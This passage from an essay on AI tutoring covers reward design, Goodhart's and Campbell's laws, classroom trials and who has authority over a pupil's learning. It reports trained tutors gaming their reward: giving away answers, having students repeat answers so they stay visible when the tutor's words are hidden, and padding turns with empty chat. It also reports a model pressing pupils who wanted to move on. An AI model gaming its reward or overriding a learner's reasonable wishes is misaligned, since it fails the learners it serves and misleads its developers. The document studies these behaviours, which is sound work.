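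|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the original problem, not a variant | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Removing the two conditions roughly doubled solution handover, a difference far outside the margin of error. The gain barely changed, and that difference is well within the margin. The 13% in the last row is misleading because 27% of that tutor's messages reached the student blank, and a blank message can't hand over a solution.

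When tested on an unseen problem, the tutor kept giving out answers even though they no longer helped. The simulated student's gain was about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it. According to the researchers, training did not remove the model's existing habit of giving answers because doing so did not reduce this gain.

Even if handover leaves the measured gain unchanged, Macina and colleagues argue against it based on research showing that people retain much less of what they read than of what they produce themselves. The simulated student can't reproduce that difference because it has no lasting memory. It takes the test with its own notes in front of it, so "learning" means only that those notes help, whereas a pupil sits most exams without notes. The developers therefore added what is known about human learners as a separate rule, and classroom trials would be needed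 to find out whether handover harms real exam results.

Another objection to handover is that pupils ought to do their own work even if they would learn as much by copying. This objection adds a second aim to the one everyone was assumed to share.

### What the reward left out

The formula does not include any particular teaching technique, so the tutor's behaviour after training shows what the reward encourages. Macina and colleagues classified their largest tutor's moves in 100 simulated lessons, which were based on transcripts of real lessons, and compared them with the same model's moves before training.

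Teachers would welcome much of the change. Requests that the student justify an answer rose from 9.0% of moves to 21.8%, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Explaining fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Nobody had told the system to ask for justifications, but a student who justifies an answer leaves written reasoning that it can use in the test.

During training, the tutor stopped assigning independent work entirely. Good tutors withdraw their support as a student improves, commonly by asking the student to try the next problem alone. The benefit appears over several problems, but every training conversation covered a single problem and ended in a test, so the tutor earned no reward for using a turn this way. Its written instructions in training said that the student should be able to solve a similar problem alone afterwards, but training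 on the reward still removed one of the main ways to prepare a student for that.

Encouragement went from 1.7% of moves before training to 2.0% after. The reward favored neither more nor less of it. A pupil close to giving up on algebra might need encouragement more than another guiding question, but the simulated student never gives up.

Other omissions came from the choice of problems, before training started. TutorRL used only problems with a single numerical answer, which a program can check easily, and Macina and colleagues built their variants from the same collection. Learning mathematics also involves proving, estimating, and deciding which equation describes a real situation, all of which are harder to check. In their 2020 Scientific American article *A Vision of AI for Joyful Education*, Chris Piech and Lisa Einstein complained that automated tutors usually set problems that are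 easy for the algorithm to interpret rather than a joy for the learner. Language models can now discuss almost any problem, but training of this kind still needs an answer that a program can check.

The evidence has limits. Besides having no lasting memory, the simulated student has no feelings and none of the misconceptions that children develop as they grow, and a tutor trained against one such student may learn to fix that model's particular mistakes. The only subject was mathematics, and the variants were close to the originals. The comparison of versions used one random starting point (or "seed"), one size of model and one saved copy of each version, so it suggests what each part does but does not prove that each is necessary. These weaknesses limit the evidence, but they also support the argument about specification, because real pupils differ from the simulated one in more ways than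 anybody has listed, and a reward might miss any of these differences.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Economists and social scientists described this problem long before anyone trained an AI tutor. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that in monetary policy, a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of an aim that can't be measured directly. The American social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law for public life in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

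A school district might test algebra by having pupils solve twenty equations. Pupils who do well can usually also turn a word problem into an equation, because their teachers taught both. If the district then ties funding to the scores, teachers might drop word problems to make time for equations. Scores would rise, but a high score would no longer show that a pupil can handle a word problem. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which can apply even when nobody is dishonest. Campbell's law also covers the loss of the word-problem lessons and cheating, such as a teacher showing the class the test paper the day before.

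Campbell himself applied the law to schools. *What Is Campbell's Law* (Ravitch, 2012) quotes his view that achievement tests can be valuable under normal teaching, but that they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort teaching once scores become the goal. Ravitch, a historian of education, blames this effect for cheating, a narrower curriculum and teaching to the test.

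TutorRL without a penalty is a clear case of Goodhart's law. A student who can solve a problem after a lesson has usually learned something, but when training rewarded the student's success rate after the lesson, the tutor raised it by giving away answers. Macina and colleagues met subtler versions while developing their method. Some tutors told the student the answer and had the student repeat it, so that it would still be visible when the tutor's words were hidden. Others filled turns with empty chat and were credited with gains the student would have made alone. A teacher who drills for the test knows she is doing it, but training can produce the same result without anyone intending it, because it reinforces any behavior that raises the success rate.

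The two laws cover only some of the omissions. Independent work resembles the district's word problems because it took time that the test rewarded spending on other things. Handover in the version without the two conditions does not fit this pattern, because it brought no higher score, and neither does the lack of encouragement. In both cases the reward did not cover the behavior and the model kept its earlier habits, so a developer who watches only for suspiciously high scores will miss these omissions.

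### Earlier choices of reward

Researchers have been choosing rewards for teaching machines since the 1960s, mostly to decide which exercise a student should do next. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson argued that any theory of instruction needs a stated objective and a scale that weighs the costs of teaching against the payoffs of achieving it. His own program for teaching German vocabulary treated each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. Its payoff was one point for each word permanently learned by the end, as measured by a later test. Compared with students who got words in random order, students who chose their own words did 53% better on that measure, and the program's students did 108% better.

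Vocabulary is one of the easiest subjects to write a full objective for. The student has a finite list of words to learn, each word is nearly independent of the others, and the test covers exactly what the student is supposed to know. Even here, Atkinson had to decide that learning a word has no value if the student forgets it by the next week.

In other cases the measure is further from the aim. Programs that use Bayesian knowledge tracing commonly move on from a skill once they estimate a 95% chance that the student has mastered it. In effect, this rewards the program each time its own estimate reaches that threshold. Rewarding it for each skill the student has really mastered would be closer to the aim and could call for quite different exercises, but no program can observe real mastery. One tutor from 2000 learned to minimise the time students spent on each problem, which can favour quick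 problems over useful ones. A 2014 project aimed to maximise the number of levels players completed in an educational game.

Test scores can leave out whole groups of students. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* describes an online course scheduler whose reward depended on the difference between students' scores on a test before the course and one after completing it. Students who drop out never take the second test, so such a reward needs another rule to account for the course driving them away. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* evaluates its scheduler on dropout as well as learning gains and the number of assignments.

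*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) gives a small example of what happens when a designer leaves forgetting out. In this simulation, a program chose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing. Its imaginary student never forgot anything, so it had no reason to review. The program earned a point for each correct quiz answer and a large bonus when the student had mastered everything, and it lost a point for every step. It brought the student to mastery in about 25 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed routine, and came to quiz slightly more and review slightly less than the routine did. Quizzes made up 36% to 39% of its choices, compared with an even third.

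### Would better measurement close the gap?

A developer could reply that these are all engineering faults that can each be fixed. The history partly supports this. Testing on a new problem made memorised answers useless, hiding the tutor's words stopped students from relying on them, and the conditions against handover and dictation dealt with much of what remained. The Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, similarly argues that Campbell regarded measurement as essential, and that the lesson of his law is to take concrete steps against distortion, not to stop testing.

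These repairs worked, though only partly, where somebody could read a conversation, recognise what had gone wrong and describe it well enough for a judge to detect. With both conditions in place, the smallest tutor still handed over solutions in 31% of dialogues, and the largest did so in 9%, no less often than before training. The rate also depends on how it is measured. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that one untrained model gave away the solution in 29% of conversations, while Macina and colleagues put the same model at 93%. The teams used different judges and instructions, and the later definition covers things like naming the method too early. "Handing over the solution" is itself a proxy, and training on a stricter or looser version of it would produce a different tutor.

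Independent work disappeared because training ended after one problem. If each training run covered five problems, with the student working alone on the last two, asking for independent work would probably raise the tutor's reward, and that might fix the omission. But a tutor that left the student competent and sick of mathematics would lose no reward until the student dropped the subject two years later. Extending the run to cover those two years would fix this too, but it would mean waiting two years for a single number that also reflects the influence of the student's teachers, friends and family. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues accept that a delayed test is the true measure of learning a topic, and note how late its result would come.

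Simulation could shorten the wait if simulated students forgot things, got tired and lost interest as real ones do. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a model to imitate how students behave and used it to train a chess tutor. In a study with people, that tutor did better than one trained with a general-purpose model playing the student. However, chess moves are easy to score, and the simulator represents students in general, not any particular one. A simulator also includes only the aspects of students that its builders measured, so they still have to decide what to include when they choose its data.

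However good the simulator is, somebody has to decide how far into a pupil's life to count outcomes. Drill looks good if the count ends at the exam, but a taste for mathematics may matter more than any particular method if outcomes are counted up to age thirty. The cutoff cannot be determined by measurement, because choosing it means deciding which parts of a person's life the tutor should serve. People who agreed that the pupil should "learn mathematics" may never have agreed on that.

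A developer could also add the missing items to the reward formula. Georgila, Core and colleagues (2019) did something similar with a system for teaching interpersonal skills, whose reward included the learner's confidence as well as learning gains. Learners who used the trained system rated their confidence significantly higher than learners in the other condition did, but their learning gains did not differ significantly. This is an improvement if confidence is worth having for its own sake or keeps people practising, but it may be harmful if it leads them to overrate their skill. The formula needed a weight for confidence, and the result shows how easily a system can increase its reward through whichever part has more room to rise.

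Encouragement would raise the same difficulty. If each encouraging remark earned a fixed bonus, training would favour praise for everything, including wrong answers. The developer could reward only deserved praise, but would then have to define "deserved" and weigh the aim of encouraging students against the aim of teaching correct algebra. Making the reward richer replaces a gap in the objective with a disagreement about weights. This is at least more honest, since everyone can now see the number and argue about it.

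Perhaps nobody needs to write the objective out in full. Teachers manage without a complete specification of "teach them algebra" because they understand what the people who hired them would consider absurd. A capable language model has some of the same background knowledge, so a developer might state the aim in a sentence of ordinary language and rely on the model to fill in the rest.

This is the best argument that incomplete specification matters less than it used to, and Macina and colleagues' results give it some support. On the benchmark of simulated lessons, they gave leading general-purpose models a plain instruction to tutor and then one that spelled out the scoring criteria. On rigour, which includes pressing students for reasons, those models scored between 0.31 and 0.48 out of 1 with the plain instruction and between 0.79 and 0.92 with the detailed one, so they could evidently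 press students for reasons when told to. The specially trained tutor reached only 0.67 with the detailed instruction.

But with the plain instruction they mostly didn't do it. Where a short instruction leaves gaps, the model follows habits it learned from text and training that other people chose for other purposes. The detailed instruction worked because its writers already knew what the benchmark would score. A school that wants rigour can ask for it, and it can also ask for encouragement and independent work once someone there notices that they are missing.

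## What a learner wants and what is good for the learner

The 14-year-old can also give the tutor instructions, and at ten at night tells it to hand over the answer. On Sunday afternoon, the same pupil might have said that a good tutor gives hints. Both are preferences, meaning things a person chooses or says they want. The request for the answer is a *passing wish*, which comes from tiredness, frustration or a deadline and may be gone by morning. The preference for hints is a *considered wish*, which the pupil has thought about and would stand by later. A considered wish resembles Gabriel's informed preference, except that the pupil actually holds it, so a tutor can ask about it.

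What is good for a pupil can differ from both what the pupil wants in the moment and what the pupil wants on reflection. A pupil may calmly decide that algebra is useless and find out at nineteen that an engineering course requires it. A passing wish can also be right, as when a pupil who is falling asleep wants to stop.

### Wanting hints and asking for answers

In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 330 students in Grades 7 to 11 at three public secondary schools in China what an AI tutor should do when a student is stuck on a maths problem. Most (65.6%) chose hints that let the student keep thinking, while 17.5% wanted more time and 13.9% wanted the tutor to ask what they hadn't understood. Only ten students (3.0%) wanted the correct answer. When the students described an ideal tutor in their own words, 54.9% said it should never give the answer directly.

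Teachers passed on the survey invitations, so some students may have written what they thought a good student should say, even though the answers were anonymous. They also answered at leisure, with no homework due. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what students want on reflection, but it is a poor guide to what they would type when stuck.

A chess experiment found both wishes in the same people. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani had more than 200 chess-club students train for twelve weeks on an app that gave everyone automatic tips at key moments. A randomly chosen group could also press a button for more help, which revealed solutions, according to Poulidis's *Research platform overview*. Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students with the button improved by 30% and students without it by 64%. The students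 with the button knew they were relying on it too much, but their requests still rose from about five per game in the first week to eleven in the last.

It is hard to argue that these students were getting what they wanted, even if they cared more about winning training games than about getting better at chess. Many of them said that pressing the button made training feel less rewarding, and they played 24% fewer training games than the others.

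### A tutor that follows students' instructions

The best-known experiment on granting such requests took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared two tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

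The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three arms, and the arms differed only during practice:

- **Control:** students had their course notes and textbook.
- **GPT Base:** students also had a chat tutor whose system instruction contained the problem and told the model to help the student solve it and to follow the student's instructions carefully.
- **GPT Tutor:** the system instruction contained the correct solution and a teacher's notes on common mistakes. It told the model to give hints, to withhold the full solution whatever the student said, and to ask for the student's own work before helping.

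| Arm | Practice score | Exam score | How well students thought they did in the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28% | 32% | (comparison group) |
| GPT Base | 14 points higher | 5 points lower | No detectable difference |
| GPT Tutor | 36 points higher | No detectable difference | Better |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the control group, while exam scores were 17% lower with GPT Base. The GPT Base students did not think they had learned less than the control group. The GPT Tutor students thought they had done better in the exam than the control group, but they had not. When asked how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the tutor's help, GPT Base students offered about two minutes more than the control group, and GPT Tutor students offered nearly four minutes more.

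GPT Base may have done harm because of how students used it. In the chat logs, their most common message was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 answered correctly only about half the time, but its wrong methods did not measurably hurt students on the matching exam problems. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, takes this as a sign that students were copying the answers without taking in the reasoning.

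GPT Tutor withheld answers but also had the teachers' solutions and notes, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from withholding answers. Practice scores counted towards students' final grades, so a student who copied an answer gained marks in practice and lost marks in the exam. Copying was bad for learning mathematics but may not have lowered the student's grade.

Students' requests also came to depend on which tutor they used. By the fourth session, GPT Tutor students most often opened a conversation by offering an attempted answer, while GPT Base students still mostly opened by asking for the answer. The GPT Tutor students had learned what their tutor responded to, without anyone persuading them that hints were better for them.

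### Newer trials

GPT-4 made errors, so a more accurate model might do less harm. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* by giving GPT-5 the correct solutions. They paid American adults to solve fraction problems, gave a randomly chosen group the assistant for the first 12, then removed it without warning for the last three. The assisted group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the unassisted group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

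Part of that gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They had excluded people who couldn't solve the early problems, but such people in the assisted group could have solved them with the assistant's help and stayed in. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment, this time testing everybody's skill first. The gap shrank, with assisted participants solving 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. In this second experiment, 61% of assisted participants said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints or clarification. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain this result.

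Larger studies outside the laboratory have found similar losses. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which covers millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, reports less study time and less learning after ChatGPT appeared. Neither study assigned AI use at random.

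The evidence is mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and let a randomly chosen group use ordinary ChatGPT. That group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later difference could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments, in which access to AI tools raised scores on tests without AI by 0.19 standard deviations on average.

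Differences in how students used the chatbot help explain why these results differ. Most undergraduates in the experiment who used ChatGPT had it explain things. The 9% who only had it do the work submitted much better essays than students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. The time students spent also matters. The undergraduates all had the same time limit and most used all of it, whereas a student at home can copy an answer and stop working. Contractor and Reyes report that Strömberg and colleagues found the loss mainly among students who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as those without it scored the same.

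Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using a tool for explanation or hints instead of having it do the work. Steering raised later test scores in four of them. In one of the other two, a tutor designed to guide students did no better than ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste in questions less often but did not improve their exam results. Overall, wanting the finished answer tends to conflict with a learner's interest in learning, but wanting AI help in general does not.

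### Questions that outlast a pupil's patience

A tutor can also err by withholding the answer for too long. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The pupils used Eedi, a maths platform that offers help after a wrong answer. A random 91 of them got a pre-written hint, and the other 74 got a chat session. For each session, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages alone or the model LearnLM drafted them. LearnLM was instructed to guide pupils with questions and not to reveal the answer. A human tutor checked every draft and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

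Pupils corrected their original mistake after 93.0% of LearnLM sessions, 91.2% of human sessions and 65.4% of written hints. They answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM session and 60.7% after a human one. The 95% interval for this difference of 5.5 percentage points runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the LearnLM sessions may have been no better than the human ones, or slightly worse. The researchers put the probability that the LearnLM sessions were better at 93.6%. One question on the next topic is also a short-term measure.

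The tutors passed about three quarters of the drafts unchanged. The most common reason for an edit was to change the pace so that pupils didn't get frustrated, which accounted for 44.3% of edits, or about one draft in nine. One tutor explained that pupils "just got frustrated" and lost all interest in the question, "so it was a case of overriding it". Another described the model trying to probe a correct answer further while the child insisted that they understood and asked to go.

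The model was going against the pupil's wish to move on, and the tutor overrode it. The reported results are for the model and tutor together, since no group in the trial received LearnLM's questions unedited. The researchers also did not test whether the pupils who said they understood really did. But the tutors, all qualified teachers, evidently thought a pupil's impatience was sometimes a good reason to stop.

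### Fitting the tutor to the learner's reactions

Some developers go further and make the learner's preference the target. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a tutor to explain and demonstrate and another to ask questions and let the student reason. Each version practised on a simulated student, a language model with a hidden preference for one of these styles. The simulated student's reply to each message served as feedback, and training changed the tutor to suit the student better unless the reply showed that the student was satisfied. A separate program then learned to work out from the conversation which style a student prefers and to switch to it after each reply.

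Shen and colleagues had a language model judge how well the tutoring fitted the student's hidden preference, and their method scored higher than describing the desired style in a prompt. They also measured the simulated student's satisfaction and the tutor's factual errors. None of these measures shows whether the student could solve problems afterwards. The system optimises how well the tutor's style matches the student's preference, as revealed in the student's next reply. Because success is defined as matching that preference, the evaluation cannot detect when the preference is bad for the student.

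The Turkish students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, so their reactions would not have revealed the problem to anyone training a system on them. Their satisfaction would instead have favoured giving answers. Such a system would also influence the preferences it is meant to match, since students who always get answers have no reason to start offering their own attempts.

This matters less when a preference concerns tone or length. If a warm tutor and a brisk one teach equally well, a student who likes briskness should get it. Explaining and demonstrating can also teach better than asking questions, especially for a beginner, and then a student who prefers them wants what is good for them. A student's reactions are also useful evidence. The British tutors read frustration as a sign that a pupil was about to stop learning, but they didn't treat contentment as proof that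 the lesson had worked.

### The argument for overriding a learner

Acting against a person's wishes for that person's own good is *paternalism*. A tutor that refuses to give a pupil the answer is mildly paternalistic, and so is nearly every teacher. The argument for it has three premises:

1. What the learner wishes for departs from what is in the learner's interest.
2. The tutor can tell that it does.
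3. The tutor has standing to act on the difference.

**What the learner wants differs from what is good for the learner.** The trials support this premise on average, with many exceptions, for people who ask for finished answers while practising something they need to learn. In the chess experiment, asking for help did harm when the problems were difficult but within the student's reach. It made little difference when they were trivial or far beyond the student. Other things besides learning, such as sleep, are also good for a pupil.

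A pupil who asks "what's the answer" may not have started, may want to check a finished solution, or may be exhausted. To distinguish these cases, a tutor needs information about the pupil, which pupils are wary of giving. In Li and colleagues' survey, 74.5% would let an AI tutor use their problem-solving steps and 55.2% how long they had been stuck, but only 34.8% whether they were paying attention. To judge better when to overrule pupils, a tutor may therefore have to monitor them in ways that most of them reject.

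Experts can also be wrong about which restrictions help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students in Berlin studied an economics text for 25 minutes. One group had an AI tutor throughout, another got it only after ten minutes of reading alone, and a third never had it. The researchers predicted that the enforced reading would help, but students with free access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that waiting does harm, but it doesn't support the restriction. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, while those with free access turned to it gradually as they read.

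Learners are not reliable judges of what helps them either. Contractor and Reyes asked the undergraduates who had worked without AI how much AI would have raised their scores a week later. On average they guessed 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect. A tutor that is unsure how much to help can start with a small hint and add more if the pupil is still stuck, which limits the harm from giving too much or too little. In Li and colleagues' survey, 52.4% chose this policy, more than any other.

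**The tutor has standing.** Knowing what is good for someone does not give you the right to impose it. A doctor who is certain that a patient should stop smoking has no right to confiscate the cigarettes. Philosophers distinguish *soft* paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are uninformed or not really voluntary, from *hard* paternalism, which overrides informed and voluntary ones. Soft paternalism is easier to defend, and it would often require only telling a pupil that copying tends to lower exam scores. But a similar warning would probably not have helped the chess students, who pressed the button even though they knew it was bad for them.

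They could have used a different kind of help, one they authorised themselves. Suppose a student asks the app on Monday to hide the button until Sunday. If the app refuses a request on Wednesday, it follows the student's considered wish over a passing one, without having to judge what is good for the student. A school tutor could ask each pupil at the start of term how it should respond to requests for answers, and many of the pupils in Li and colleagues' survey would presumably choose hints. The pupil must be able to change the rule, because a considered wish can go out of date. A pupil who asked in September for only hints may have a sick parent in November and need to get the homework done.

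Even if all three premises hold, refusing is justified only if it helps the student. In the Turkish exam, students who had practiced with GPT Tutor did no better than students who had practiced with only books, so its refusals prevented a loss but produced no gain. The GPT Tutor students also couldn't open other websites during practice, and staff were watching them. A pupil at home can paste the equation into another chatbot within seconds if a tutor refuses to solve it.

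### An adult who needs only the result

A carpenter asks a tutoring app for the length of a diagonal brace across a frame 3 metres by 1.8 metres. The answer is about 3.5 metres, and the carpenter wants to cut the wood. A tutor that responds by asking what the carpenter remembers about right-angled triangles misunderstands the carpenter's interest, which is in building a frame that fits.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that relying on such answers could weaken the carpenter's geometry skills. That might justify offering to explain the method, but it doesn't justify withholding the number, because a competent adult is entitled to decide which skills are worth keeping. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, most of the adults who had the assistant used it mainly to get answers. This may have been a sensible use of their time, since their pay didn't depend on getting problems right.

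The case changes if the carpenter has enrolled in a course for a surveying exam and told the app to make sure they remember the trigonometry. Even if they ask for the length in the same words, their own goal now gives the tutor a reason to answer with a hint.

### A student with a disability

Some students ask for help because the tutor's way of teaching makes it hard for them to use. One student might type with an eye tracker at a few words a minute. GPT Tutor was instructed to give no help until students had shown their work and said where they were stuck. That takes most students a minute, but it might take this student the whole practice period, and every further question from the tutor would add to the delay. Another student, who has trouble holding several steps in mind, might ask to see the whole method at once because, when the tutor asks one question at a time, they forget the first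 steps before reaching the last.

In both cases the request can look like an attempt to avoid work, so a tutor that goes by the wording will misread it. An explanation from the student may not help, because GPT Tutor was also instructed to ignore attempts to override its instructions.

A tutor that gave these students every answer would fail them too, because they have as much to gain from learning algebra as their classmates. The designer has to separate what the lesson teaches from what it only happens to require. If the lesson is about solving equations, the designer can remove demands on typing speed, reading speed and memory for the tutor's last four questions. The tutor can accept a spoken answer, offer a choice of next steps, or show a complete worked example and ask the student to solve a different equation. If students or their schools can switch on these options in advance, nobody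 has to disclose a diagnosis during an exercise, and the tutor doesn't have to infer one.

### A young child

Suppose a seven-year-old reading a story with an AI tutor reaches the word "through" and asks the tutor to say it. Few things are more clearly in the child's interest than learning to read, because reading serves nearly every aim the child could later have. But the child probably has no considered wish about how to learn, so the tutor can't appeal to one when deciding how to respond.

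It is much less clear that the tutor can tell when to help. The Turkish and British trials involved teenagers, so we can't infer from them how long a seven-year-old should struggle with a word. A child that young may not be able to say whether the trouble is the spelling, tiredness or boredom. Enjoying the story also matters, both as part of a good childhood and because a child who comes to hate reading will do less of it. The tutor may serve the child better by saying the word and returning to it on the next page than by giving a long series of prompts.

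The premise about standing is the easiest to accept here, since adults routinely make decisions for young children, partly to protect what some philosophers call the child's right to an open future. But that authority belongs to the adults, and the tutor has only what they delegate to it. A father who wants the story finished before bedtime and a teacher who wants the child to sound out every word would give the tutor conflicting instructions.

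## Who has a claim to decide: learners, parents, teachers and the state

The father and the teacher may both be right. The father can see that the child is exhausted, and the teacher knows from earlier classes that sounding out hard words helps children by spring. When the child reaches "through", the tutor still has to say the word or wait. Whose instruction the tutor should follow depends on who has *authority* over the decision, meaning the right to make it and have others respect it even when they think it is mistaken.

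People often confuse authority with *expertise*, which is knowledge of what works, or with having a *stake*, which means standing to gain or lose from the result. A reading researcher may know more than a child's parent or teacher about how children decode words and still have no say over how that child spends the evening. School board members often have authority over reading lessons without knowing much about teaching. Classmates, future employers and the company that sells the tutor all have a stake in how well the child reads, which is a reason to consider them but doesn't entitle any of them to decide.

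Authority can also be divided. A father can set his child's bedtime without having any say over the school's reading scheme. Similarly, different people may have the best claim to decide whether a child uses an AI tutor at all, which topics it covers, how it teaches them and who sees the transcripts.

### Learners and an open future

A competent adult has the simplest claim to decide, because the education will shape the adult's own life. That claim ends where other people depend on what the adult learns. A body that licenses surveyors can require trigonometry even if an applicant would rather skip it, because clients rely on the licence.

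Children can't yet make many choices for themselves, such as which religion to follow or what work to do. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults hold the right to make these choices in trust for children until they grow up. Adults can violate that right in advance by closing off options. In Feinberg's example, someone who cuts off the legs of a baby who can't yet walk has already violated the baby's right to walk down the street.

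This right limits what everyone may do, including the child. A ten-year-old who hates fractions can't give up maths, because at twenty she might want to be a nurse. A parent can't have the tutor teach only what the family business needs. But nobody can ask the future adult what she wants, so the right rules out some decisions without settling who makes the rest.

The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing keeps every option open. A child who practises the violin for three hours a day gives up most of what she could have done in gymnastics, and a child who samples everything may never get good at anything. The right to an open future works better as a minimum standard. It rules out an education that prepares a child for only one kind of life, but it doesn't help a tutor choose between exam drill and an algebra puzzle.

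### What parents can claim

Somebody has to decide for young children, and parents usually know their children best and care about them most. John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), derived parents' power from their duty to look after children who can't yet reason for themselves. On this view parents are trustees, whose authority shrinks as the child matures and fails where they clearly harm the child. It is also weak on questions where a teacher knows more, such as the best order for teaching letter sounds.

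Other defences start from the parents' own interests. The political theorist William Galston gives great weight to "expressive liberty", the freedom to live by your own view of what makes life worthwhile. For many people, raising children in a faith or tradition is a large part of living that way. This would give parents a claim even where a stranger would choose slightly better for the child. However, the child is a separate person, and freedom to live by your own values doesn't normally include power over someone else's life.

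Brighouse and Swift, in *Family Values* (2014), base parents' rights on the relationship between parent and child. Children need a close relationship with an adult who has real discretion over their care, and adults get something from it that they can't get elsewhere. Parents therefore need room to share what they love, such as bedtime stories or worship, but they can do this without controlling the school's curriculum. On this view, the father would have a strong claim over how tonight's story goes and a much weaker one over how the school teaches reading.

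John Stuart Mill added a political reason in *On Liberty* (1859), warning that a general state education would mould people to be exactly like one another. Spreading authority among families reduces this danger, which could grow if one model taught millions of children. Mill's argument supports having alternatives to a single official tutor, but it doesn't show that any particular parent chooses well.

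### Teachers and the public

Teachers base their claim on professional judgement. Under the *Recommendation concerning the Status of Teachers* (1966), an international standard from UNESCO and the International Labour Organization, teachers should have the essential role in choosing and adapting teaching material, because they are particularly qualified to judge what suits their pupils, but only "within the framework of approved programmes". Knowing how to teach fractions is not enough to decide how many music lessons to give up for them. Professional judgement covers deciding that a pupil should wait for a third hint, but not setting the AI tutor to argue for the teacher's own political party.

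The public has a claim because today's pupils will vote, sit on juries and live alongside everyone else, and because some children need protection from their parents' neglect. In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political philosopher Amy Gutmann argues that parents, citizens and professional educators should share authority over education, so that a society consciously shapes its next generation through public argument and democratic decisions. She rejects giving all authority to the state, to parents, or to experts who try to maximise each child's future choices.

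Gutmann sets two limits on what a majority may decide. *Nonrepression* forbids using education to stifle rational discussion of different ways of living and of organising society. *Nondiscrimination* forbids excluding any educable child from education. A school board could therefore vote for more drill or more music, but not for a tutor that refuses to discuss criticism of the government. Gutmann also wants teachers to have enough independence to resist repression and do more than follow a script, but not so much that they stop answering to the public.

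Some parents will reject the limits themselves. Teaching children to weigh different ways of living includes teaching them to weigh their parents' way, and a family that regards its faith as settled truth may see this as an attack on that faith. Gutmann answers that future citizens need this ability, but she can't offer that argument to such a family as a compromise.

### What the human-rights texts provide

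The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) is a statement of principles. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) and the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) are treaties, which bind the countries that ratify them. The United States has signed both but has not ratified them.

| Provision | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Declaration, Article 26 | Everyone has a right to education, and elementary education must be free and compulsory. Education must aim at "the full development of the human personality", respect for human rights, and tolerance between nations and racial or religious groups. Parents have "a prior right to choose the kind of education" their children get. |
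| Covenant, Article 13 | Education must also develop the sense of human dignity and enable everyone to take part effectively in a free society. Parents may choose non-state schools that meet the state's minimum standards, and may ensure religious and moral education "in conformity with their own convictions". |
| Children's convention, Article 5 | States must respect parents' responsibility to guide children in exercising the children's own rights, in a way consistent with the child's "evolving capacities". |
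| Children's convention, Article 12 | Children who can form views may express them on all matters affecting them, and adults must give those views "due weight" according to age and maturity. |
| Children's convention, Article 29 | Education must develop the child's personality, talents and abilities to their fullest potential. It must also develop respect for human rights, the child's parents, the child's own culture and language, national values, other civilisations and the natural environment, and prepare the child for responsible life in a free society. |

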